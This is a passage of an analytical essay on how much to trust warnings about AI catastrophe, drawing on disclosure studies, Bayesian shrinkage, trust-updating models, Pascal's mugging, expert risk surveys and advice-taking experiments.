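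Still, most of this research is about ordinary people and small stakes. Executives who answer to investors face much stronger incentives than blood donors, and the drug trials show that such incentives can bias results about as much as a cynic would expect. Naive cynicism probably describes how people judge a departing researcher like Coxon better than it describes how they judge a company.

Attacking the source is also easier than answering the argument, because the listener has to consider only who is speaking (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*). The same review describes evidence that people protect themselves from a threatening message by calling up a negative stereotype of the sender. Few messages are more threatening than a warning that everyone may die, so some of the suspicion of the people who give it may come from the content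 of the warning. That part of the suspicion is not evidence about whether they are reliable.

### What disclosure does to readers

If people are too suspicious of interested sources, telling them about the interest could make their judgments worse. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this on American doctors. The researchers presented 503 specialists in internal medicine with summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 responded, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of the medical journal NEJM. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding.

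The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But NEJM Clinician reports that they were less likely to consider a trial rigorous, have confidence in it or prescribe the drug if a pharmaceutical company had funded the trial. They trusted trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency, the most. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors downgraded industry-funded research by a similar amount whether its quality was high or low.

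This worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. They are only partly right. A summary can show that a trial was large, randomised and blinded, which are good reasons to believe it whoever paid for it. But it may not show that the company gave the competing drug at a poor dose, or ran the trial only because it expected to win. A rigorous design doesn't remove those problems, so it is reasonable to discount even a rigorous trial somewhat if the company paid for it.

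Suppose half of new drugs are better than the old one, and an independent trial favours the new drug in 80% of those cases and in 20% of the others. A favourable result then raises a doctor's confidence that the new drug is better from 50% to 80%. Flacco and colleagues found that company-funded trials had 2.8 times the odds of a favourable result compared with independent trials. Company-funded trials would show that excess if they favoured 90% of the better drugs and 58% of the rest, and a favourable result would then raise confidence only to 61%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation attributes the whole excess to bias, so it probably overstates the right discount. But a doctor who made no adjustment would almost certainly be too trusting.

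In two similar experiments, doctors seem to have made little or no adjustment. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of 75 real company-funded trials. Some versions left out the funding, some named the company, and some also listed the authors' financial ties to it. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder than when it mentioned no interests, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties. Both differences could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect only big effects, and the data were consistent with a fall of as much as 1.3 points.

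*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) found much the same among 395 Dutch psychiatrists who read about an invented antipsychotic. They rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't. Yet they strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence a study's results. They evidently didn't apply that general belief to the trial in front of them. They did, however, rate a trial that favoured the new drug 0.81 points less credible than one that found it no better.

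The American doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, while the French and Dutch doctors didn't know the purpose of their studies. The studies also differed in the doctors' nationality and specialty and in the wording of the disclosures, so we can't be sure that the doctors' knowledge explains the results. But it seems likely that people discount a claim because of its source's interest mostly when something draws their attention to that interest. If so, ordinary disclosure affects people less than its supporters and critics expect.

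### Who delivers the warning about AI?

There is little direct evidence on how the messenger affects warnings about AI, because most researchers vary the message instead. For example, Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the strongest. One experiment on AI's environmental effects did vary the messenger. It made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but the experiment did not test a rival.

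The most relevant evidence comes from Engagious (2026), which tested AI messages on the American public in two rounds. The first script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building the technology, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which had a sizable persuasive effect.

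This fits the idea that people discount testimony from interested sources and respond better to events, but it is a weak test of that idea. The second script changed the content as well as the messenger, and the full extent of the incident became public between the two rounds, so respondents in the second round may already have been more worried. A proper test would give different groups the same warning, attributed to Amodei for one group, a Chinese minister for another and METR for a third. It would also need a version with checkable evidence, to show whether the name still mattered.

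The split between liberals and conservatives doesn't show that either group was biased, because the two groups may have started with different views of the danger or of the three men.

### Too much and too little

People are most likely to discount a rival too much when they could judge the claim without relying on the rival but dismiss it because of who made it. Someone makes this mistake if they reject outside audits because Amodei proposed them, or doubt the Hugging Face incident because Amodei cited it, even though OpenAI itself disclosed it. The mistake is more likely when the listener assumes that whatever helps the rival must hurt them, or when somebody has just drawn attention to the rival's motives. In September, Americans who heard about Amodei's essay through Trump's call to Huang were in a similar position to Kesselheim's doctors, except that the person pointing out Amodei's motives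 had interests of his own.

People tend to discount too little when a source's interest is easy to overlook. A customer reading about a model's safety in a product announcement knows that a company wrote it, just as the Dutch psychiatrists knew that drug companies influence trials, but may not adjust for it. People also discount too little when a source stays quiet before misleading them. In the shapes game, informed players sometimes let their partner suggest an answer first, then argued for the wrong one, and 74% of the partners ended up choosing it.

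People may also trust sources on their own side too much, although the evidence for this is weaker. People supported the arms plan more when it was attributed to Reagan than when it was attributed to neutral analysts. That is reasonable if presidents look after their country's interests, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan was good.

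## Should a much larger estimate than expected be believed less?

Someone may doubt a warning because of its size for either of two reasons. One is that every estimate is partly error, so a listener should move only part of the way towards it, which statisticians call shrinkage. The other is that a huge claim is a sign of an unreliable source. With shrinkage alone, a larger claim still moves the listener further than a smaller one if both are equally error-prone. If size also reduces trust in the source, a large enough claim moves the listener less than a modest one would, and may hardly move them at all.

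### Shrinkage

Suppose a listener expects AI-assisted cyberattacks to cause about $10 billion of damage a year by 2030, and an expert then puts the figure at $1 trillion. For scale, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Damage estimates tend to be wrong by some factor, not by a fixed number of dollars, so it is easiest to work on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the damage by ten. The expert's figure is two steps above the listener's. Suppose the listener's prior, centered on $10 billion, has a spread (a standard deviation) of half a step, so the listener is about 95% sure that the true figure lies between $1 billion and $100 billion.

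Call the true value t, the centre of the prior m and the expert's report r, all measured in steps. P is the variance of the prior, which is its spread squared, and E is the variance of the expert's error. If both follow a bell curve, the prior probability of a value t is proportional to exp(−(t − m)²/2P), and the probability of the report given t is proportional to exp(−(r − t)²/2E). Bayes' rule multiplies the two. The product is another bell curve, which peaks where

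(t − m)/P = (r − t)/E

Solving for t gives the listener's new estimate:

t = m + P/(P + E) × (r − m)

The weight on the report is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. In the example, the prior variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. If the expert's error also has a spread of half a step, the weight is 0.25/0.5, or one half, so the listener moves one step out of two and ends at $100 billion. If the spread is a whole step, the weight is 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, and the listener ends at about $25 billion.

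A forecast can easily be off by that much. For example, multiplying four independent guesses, each with a spread of half a step, gives a forecast with a spread of one step.

Amodei derived an equivalent formula in 2011, long before he began warning about swarms of AI agents. The charity evaluator GiveWell had asked him how far donors should trust rough estimates of the good a charity does. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published the result in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky gives the example of a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars, which most people would rightly trust less than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He also cites a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, and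 one with a hundred gets 4.88.

The weight in the formula doesn't depend on how large the claim is. If the expert had said $10 trillion, the listener with a weight of one half would have moved to about $316 billion. Someone who would have moved for a claim of $100 billion, but stays at $10 billion because they find $1 trillion absurd, needs a justification other than this formula.

### When a large claim lowers trust

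The shrinkage formula takes for granted that the expert's figure depends on the true damage. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a listener who isn't sure of that. With probability τ, which is the listener's trust, the report comes from the process that the source claims to use, and σ is its likelihood under that process. With probability 1 − τ it comes from some other process, under which its likelihood is ρ. The listener applies Bayes' rule to the mixture:

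likelihood of the report = τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

Hahn and colleagues average reliable and unreliable sources in the same way. When a listener fully trusts a source, only the ratio between likelihoods matters, so a message that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not has the same effect whether the message is common or rare. Noor and Yang drop that property, keep the other basic properties of Bayes' rule, and prove that the listener must then behave as if using this average.

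Their example is a text message asking for money, which looks like an emergency if it comes from a relative and like a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. To use invented numbers, suppose each has a 10% chance of needing money. The relative asks 40% of the time when in need and 4% of the time otherwise. The acquaintance asks 1% of the time when in need and 0.1% of the time otherwise, so both are ten times as likely to ask when in need. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a scammer is posing as the person, and that scammers always ask. A request from the relative then raises the probability of need to 48%. A request from the acquaintance raises it only to 17%, because acquaintances ask so rarely that the sender is probably a scammer.

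After the report, the listener's trust is

τσ / (τσ + (1 − τ)ρ)

where σ and ρ now stand for the overall probability of the report under each process, given what the listener believed beforehand. Trust falls whenever the report was more likely to come from the other process.

In the $1 trillion example, suppose the listener is initially 80% confident that the expert's figure depends on the facts, in which case its error has a spread of half a step. If the figure doesn't depend on the facts, suppose it follows a bell curve centred on the same $10 billion with a spread of two steps, so that anything from $100 million to $1 trillion would be unremarkable. A figure near $1 trillion is about 12 times as likely in the second case as in the first. The odds that the figure depends on the facts therefore fall from 4:1 to about 4:12, so the listener's trust falls from 80% to 25%. The listener should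 move to $100 billion if the figure depends on the facts, as before, and stay at $10 billion if it doesn't. Averaging the two on the logarithmic scale, with weights of 25% and 75%, gives about $18 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for other claims. Its last column is for a listener whose prior has the same centre but twice the spread.

| Claim | Estimate with shrinkage alone | Trust after the claim | Estimate with 80% initial trust | The same, with a prior twice as wide |
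|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $32 billion | 83% | $26 billion | $47 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 25% | $18 billion | $134 billion |
| $10 trillion | $316 billion | 0.4% | $10 billion | $80 billion |

A claim of about $230 billion persuades the listener with the narrower prior most, moving their estimate to nearly $30 billion. An expert who believed the harm would be $1 trillion would persuade this listener more by saying $230 billion. So even a sincere warner can have a reason to understate, which fits Coxon's complaint that executives soften their language in the press.

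The estimates in the table are medians of the listener's beliefs. A government deciding how much to spend on defences should care more about average damage, which depends most on the worst cases. For the listener with the narrower prior, the average is about $19 billion before any claim. It rises to about $40 billion after the $100 billion claim, $50 billion after the $1 trillion claim and $21 billion after the $10 trillion claim. The $1 trillion claim therefore matters more for planning than the $18 billion estimate suggests, because a 25% chance that the expert is right is still worth preparing for.

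The result also depends on what the listener thinks an unreliable source would say. The example assumes that unreliable experts make wild estimates. Suppose instead that they are timid and repeat something within about half a step of the conventional $10 billion. Then the $1 trillion claim is a sign that the expert has looked into the question. Trust rises to 99%, and the estimate moves almost all the way to $100 billion. Discounting a surprising claim because of its source therefore makes sense when bad sources in the field tend to exaggerate, but much less sense when they tend to repeat the consensus, and AI has bad sources of both kinds.

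### Repeated warnings

Lowering trust in a source after every implausible message can go badly wrong over time. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) examines a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which listeners update their beliefs and their trust together. In this model, if somebody tells you that the Earth is flat, you find the claim very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable.

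In this model, a listener might start by thinking a danger is 1% likely and having two-thirds trust in a source, the starting trust used in the simulations. The first warning raises the listener's probability of danger to 2% and lowers trust to 50%. The second leaves the probability at 2% and lowers trust to 41%. The listener now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so a third warning lowers the probability of danger to 1.4%. The source may have been right each time, and the listener has no outside evidence that it was wrong.

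In earlier simulations that von Sydow and colleagues summarise, isolated listeners who adjusted their trust this way did about as well as listeners who kept it fixed, and somewhat worse when sources were fairly reliable. They did better when their priors matched the true frequency of what they were judging. In the newer simulations, groups of 50 listeners also talked to one another. Those who adjusted their trust got closer to the truth at first, but some groups split into lasting camps, each treating the other's evidence as support for its own view. This happened even though the model includes no motives or grudges.

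This is a good reason to base trust on outcomes where possible. Forecasters deserve less trust if they were wrong about something that has already happened, but if they merely disagree with the listener, they deserve less only to the extent that the listener's view was well founded.

### How sure should the listener have been?

In the table, doubling the spread of the prior raises the response to the $1 trillion claim from $18 billion to $134 billion. The source, its trustworthiness and the listener's best guess stay the same, but the listener is less sure of that guess.

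Few people could say whether their prior has a spread of half a step or a whole one, but they can check what each implies. The chance that damage exceeds $1 trillion is about 1 in 30,000 under the narrower prior and about 1 in 44 under the wider one. A listener who can't defend odds of 1 in 30,000 should not use the narrower prior, even if $1 trillion sounds absurd.

The record of AI forecasts suggests that wide priors are wiser. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. The wording of the question changed the estimate even more than the passing of time did.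 In the latest survey, researchers gave 2098 as the year when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question. If experts' central estimates can differ by 56 years because of the wording, a layperson's prior about AI probably shouldn't be narrow.

A wide prior leaves the listener more exposed to exaggeration. After the $10 trillion claim, the listener with the wider prior still estimates the harm at $80 billion, which is a lot to concede to a source that is probably unreliable.

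The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. If the expert had said $100 million, two steps below the narrower prior, the listener's estimate would have moved only to about $5.6 billion, and trust in the expert would have fallen to the same 25%. If two people start at $10 billion and $1 trillion and trust an expert equally, each can come to doubt the expert for giving the other's figure. Noor and Yang show that this kind of confirmation bias can arise in listeners who apply Bayes' rule correctly but don't fully trust what they hear.

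Under the rule of discounting for surprise, Huang's 0%, taken literally, counts as the most extreme estimate anyone gave in September. On a scale of odds, 0% is infinitely far from any prior that allows some danger.

### Miracles and extraordinary claims

The idea that surprising testimony needs stronger support is much older than these formulas. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a report makes an event more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the event. For an event with a prior of 1%, the ratio must be more than 99.

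The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." The slogan is right if "extraordinary" means improbable given what the listener already knows, but people often use it to mean dramatic or upsetting. A claim that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe requires much less evidence than a claim that catastrophe is coming. To move from 1% to 10%, someone needs evidence that is 11 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To move from 1% to above 50%, they need evidence that is more than 99 times as likely.

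Several ordinary reports can together amount to extraordinary evidence. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, by Bovens and Hartmann, gives a formula that combines how surprising the information is, how reliable the sources are and how well their reports fit together. If three independent sources, each as good as the neutral one in the earlier table, warn of a danger, someone who thought it 1% likely should raise their estimate to 7.5% after the first warning, 39% after the second and 84% after the third.

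Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they agree on something specific. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder in Tokyo, where the body is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares on a map. One witness says it is in squares 41 to 60, and another says 51 to 70. If each witness is 8 times as likely to make their report when it is true as when it is false, the probability that the body is in the ten squares on which they agree is 74%. If they instead say 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, they agree on the same ten squares, but the probability is 86%. Likewise, two researchers who independently described the same unlikely route to disaster would be more convincing than two who agreed only that AI is dangerous.

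### The most alarming estimate of many

The public mostly hears about estimates that were picked because they are striking. The largest of several estimates tends to be too high even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Part of that option's lead usually comes from an error in its favor, so on average it turns out to be worth less than estimated.

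When three options have equal true value, the highest estimate is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options the figure is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The error in the damage estimates has a standard deviation of half a step, where a step is a factor of ten. So if 30 equally good experts each estimate the damage and a newspaper reports the highest figure, it will on average be about ten times too high. The lowest figure would be about ten times too low. The median would be close to the truth if the experts shared no bias, but it is less newsworthy.

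The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is much bigger than the others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error in their original paper. When the three options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07. So a warning about the worst of many ranked dangers should be discounted heavily if the dangers looked similar, and hardly at all if one stood out.

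The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving an estimate toward what was expected beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's that overlaps heavily with it and also uses a Bayesian analysis. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that Karnofsky's post addresses much the same problem without naming the curse.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

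Some claims are so large that discounting them seems not to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The notation stands for repeated powers, and even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, more than 7 trillion levels high. The chance that the stranger is telling the truth is minute, but multiplying it by the number of deaths still gives a vast expected loss, so a person who only minimised expected deaths would pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by raising the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds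 the loss.

Bigger claims are less likely, but their probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger harm. Yudkowsky considered the common view that simpler hypotheses deserve higher probabilities, where a hypothesis is simple if a short computer program can describe it. A very short program can write down 3^^^^3, so on this view the probability falls much more slowly than the number of victims grows.

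People have proposed several ways out, and each has a drawback.

- **Shrink the estimate.** Karnofsky assumed that the value of a person's possible actions has a prior centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and that an estimate of X has an error with a spread of X, because wild claims are wildly uncertain. The weight on the estimate is then 1/(1 + X²), and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so bigger threats deserve less attention. The result depends on using a bell curve, which gives extreme values almost no probability. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment under the post that this is the wrong shape for the mugger.
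- **Penalise vast claims directly.** The listener could lower the prior in proportion to the number of people whom a hypothesis puts at their mercy. This deals with the mugger, but the listener would then have to reject some physical theories even after overwhelming observations in their favour. *Pascal's Muggle* discusses penalties of this kind, and why a penalty based on complexity alone is too weak.
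- **Put a ceiling on value.** If the value of saving lives levels off, no promise can outweigh every improbability. But suppose the value of n good lives is 1 − 1/n². Ten lives for certain are then worth 0.99, and a 90% chance of any number of lives, however large, is worth at most 0.9. Few people would accept that.
- **Distrust the number.** A liar can say "a trillion" as easily as "ten", so beyond some point a larger number tells the listener nothing more about the danger. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made this argument, which resembles Noor and Yang's model. It works only if the listener's prior for real harm falls faster than the harm grows. Otherwise the small remaining trust is enough to bring the problem back.

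Most people refuse the mugger without deciding which answer is right. Yudkowsky did too, writing that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

Amodei also commented under Karnofsky's post that maximising expected value may be the right goal in principle, but that explicit calculations of it are usually misleading because the quantities are too hard to estimate, and that rules of thumb often do better. An argument for a policy that depends on multiplying a guessed probability by the value of humanity's whole future is open to the same objection, including when it comes from an AI company.

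### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) raised a problem with very small probabilities that are meant to reassure. A probability that comes from an argument is only as good as the argument:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of an accident if it does, the overall chance of an accident is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

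Someone who is 95% sure of the reasoning behind Huang's 0%, and would put the danger at 10% if that reasoning failed, should put it at 0.5% overall. The formula also pulls down extreme warnings. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses near certainty. A reader who is 80% sure of the book's argument, and would otherwise put the danger at 10%, should end at 82%.

In his exchange with Ord, Karnofsky objected that allowing a fixed chance of error, as this method does, isn't enough when an estimate is far from the prior, since a person can think a calculation is 99.99% likely to be wrong and still let it dictate the decision. Ord answered that the method is consistent with Bayes' rule and that the disagreement is about the shape of the prior. That seems right. If the prior is a bell curve, extreme outcomes are so improbable that an argument for them barely matters. If disasters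 are rare but occasionally enormous, as wars and pandemics have been, the prior has a fatter tail, and a moderately good argument can matter a great deal.

### Are warnings about AI like the mugger's threat?

Nobody thinks the mugger's threat is at all likely, so it has force only because the number is so large. Experts who warn of AI catastrophe give probabilities far from tiny. AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. In the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio.

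The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it looks. People tend to give probabilities as round numbers, and only 51% of the respondents answered 10% or more, so the median might have stayed at 5% if a few dozen of them had been slightly less worried.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the survey's estimate. The question has no time limit and includes disempowerment, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The results depend heavily on who chooses to answer. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question before the talks began was 50.5%.

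The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, asked a narrower question in May and June 2026. It wanted the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years, and it asked separately about slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. These were the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
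|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest of these figures, 0.08%, is 1 chance in 1,250. A catastrophe, as defined, would kill at least 800 million people, so even this figure amounts to at least 640,000 expected deaths. That is enough to take the risk seriously without supposing 3^^^^3 victims. However, the figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and the definition leaves out disempowerment, which AI Impacts counted.

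Experts disagree even about smaller disasters in the near future. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and 16% by 2031. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the 18 risks overlap and some of the harms would build up gradually rather than in a single event. But the gap suggests that such surveys have large errors, which calls for shrinking their estimates a lot.

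The figure of 10% turns up so often that it looks better supported than it is. Geoffrey Hinton said in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The paper attributes this to the models' training data, which probably included the published polls. The models would presumably have answered much the same whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement is almost no evidence of it. Human experts also read the polls, and some probably repeat the number.

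Reporting also adds errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as the next decade, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the claim much more extreme.

Suppose a listener starts at 1%, hears 10% from a source they trust, and considers the two estimates equally uncertain. Shrinkage on the log-odds scale then moves them to about 3%, which is well below 10% but not tiny.

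To treat the 10% as a mugger's number, the listener would have to start from a much lower probability, say one in a million, and be very sure of it. Almost any doubt about the source would then be enough to keep the listener's estimate where it started. But the listener needs an argument for that starting estimate, and as Ord and his colleagues point out, the argument could be wrong. Few people are 99.9999% sure of any argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If there is even a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the danger would then be 10%, the probability is at least one in 1,000.

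Tiny probabilities become relevant again when someone uses a warning to ask for something. Even if the danger is 10%, one person's donation or vote may change it by less than a billionth, and an appeal that multiplies such a figure by billions of lives is much closer to Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky has said that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue this way. Decisions by governments and AI companies, however, could plausibly change the risk by a noticeable amount.

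Karnofsky's rule of thumb is to require more evidence the more people ask of him. A listener who puts the risk at 3% might therefore support outside evaluators in every laboratory, which would be cheap and useful even if the danger turned out to be small, but want much better evidence before supporting a decades-long halt to AI development.

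## How do people treat estimates far from their own?

Under the shrinkage formula, a listener gives an expert's figure the same weight no matter how far it is from their own. If the listener also doubts the source, very distant figures should get less weight. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on what people actually do, mostly with questions about everyday facts.

### Estimate, hear another estimate, revise

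In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees somebody else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the other person's estimate that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, by Yaniv and Milyavsky, includes a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened. The participant has guessed 1905 and sees that an adviser guessed 1830. Someone who then settles on 1876 has moved 29 of the 75 years toward the adviser's guess, giving the advice a weight of 0.39. Ignoring the advice would be a weight of 0, and adopting it fully would be a weight of 1. Moving halfway would have given 1867 or 1868, close to the actual opening in 1869.

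On average, people move 39% of the way toward another person's estimate, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which covered 53 articles and 17,296 participants. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best policy is to move 50%, because the errors partly cancel. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting. The true average may be below 39%, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies in which people moved less had gone unpublished, and because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero.

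People would lose little by moving 39% of the way toward another estimate instead of 50%, if they did so every time. Suppose two independent estimates each have a typical error of 100 (the square root of the average squared error). Averaging them cuts the error to 71, and moving 39% of the way cuts it to 72. But Yaniv and Milyavsky found that people kept their first answer in 38 to 40% of cases. Someone who ignores the advice 40% of the time and moves 65% of the way otherwise also moves 39% on average, but their typical error falls only to 85. They lose about half the benefit they would get by moving 39% every time, unless they ignore the advice mainly when their own answer is better.

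People give more weight to advisers who are described as better. They moved 32% of the way toward the adviser's estimate when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. By the shrinkage formula, an adviser whose errors are one and a half times as large as the listener's should get a weight of 31%, and one whose errors are half as large should get 80%. So 32% may be about right for a poor adviser, but 48% looks too low for an expert.

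### Near, far and very far

How far advice is from a person's own estimate matters less with a single adviser than psychologists once thought. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) report six experiments in which a total of 344 participants estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of historical events. A computer generated the advice from each participant's own estimate. The advice was 5% to 75% above or below that estimate in the first experiment, and up to 150% above it in some later ones.

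People gave the least weight to advice very close to their own estimate. In the first experiment, they kept their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time after seeing the nearest advice, but they became more confident in it. That added confidence is sensible if the adviser reached the figure independently, but less sensible if the advice is the much-repeated 10% chance of AI catastrophe.

Participants gave advice the most weight when it was about 64% away from their own estimate, and seemed to give it slightly less weight beyond that. The drop is doubtful. In Schultze and colleagues' pooled data for more distant advice, it could have been due to chance, and it was statistically significant in only three of the six experiments. Participants still moved their estimates further as the advice became more distant. Someone who first guessed 1,000 km would move further after hearing 2,500 km than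 after hearing 1,600 km, though perhaps by a slightly smaller share of the gap.

None of this shows how people treat very extreme estimates. The most distant advice was two and a half times the participant's own figure, whereas an expert who says $1 trillion to a listener expecting $10 billion is giving a figure a hundred times the listener's. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that people might shift less if the advice were more extreme than the advice they tested.

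When people hear several estimates, they seem to favour the ones near their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students to date 24 events from the last 300 years and then showed them two, four or eight estimates by earlier students. They compared the revised answers with the results of various simple rules. With four or eight estimates, the answers were closest to a rule they call egocentric trimming, which drops the one or two estimates furthest from one's own and averages the rest. With two estimates, the median of the student's own estimate and the two others fitted slightly better.

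The table gives the average error in years, first for the students and then for three rules applied to the same estimates.

| Estimates received | Students' first answers | Students' revised answers | Drop the one furthest from one's own | Drop the one furthest from the group | Median of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 50.2 | 44.6 | 41.2 | 41.1 |
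| 8 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 40.2 | 38.0 | 36.9 |

With eight estimates, the students' revised answers were off by 11 years more than the median was. Egocentric trimming accounts for only three or four of those years, since a student who had consistently dropped the one or two estimates furthest from their own would have been off by 40 or 41 years. The rest probably comes from students not following any rule consistently, including the many times they kept their first answer. Trimming did more harm with two estimates, where it meant throwing away half the advice.

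Dropping an outlier can be reasonable, because dropping the estimate furthest from the group did nearly as well as taking the median. An estimate far from everybody else's is quite likely to be a wild guess, but if it is far only from yours, your own estimate may be the wild guess.

These results are consistent with each other if people with one adviser can do little except accept or reject the advice, while people with several can choose whose advice to follow. Someone who heard both Hubinger's 10% and Huang's 0% in September could choose between them.

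### What a surprising claim does to its source

People could favour estimates close to their own without thinking less of the advisers who gave distant ones. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether making an unexpected claim also damages the speaker's reputation.

In one experiment, 131 people read short descriptions of speakers on six topics and rated each speaker's reliability from 0 to 10. Some participants read that one speaker, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Participants then read a claim by each speaker and rated that speaker again. Some read that Michael recommended plenty of fluids for a severe cough, and others that he recommended Valium. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by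 1.12.

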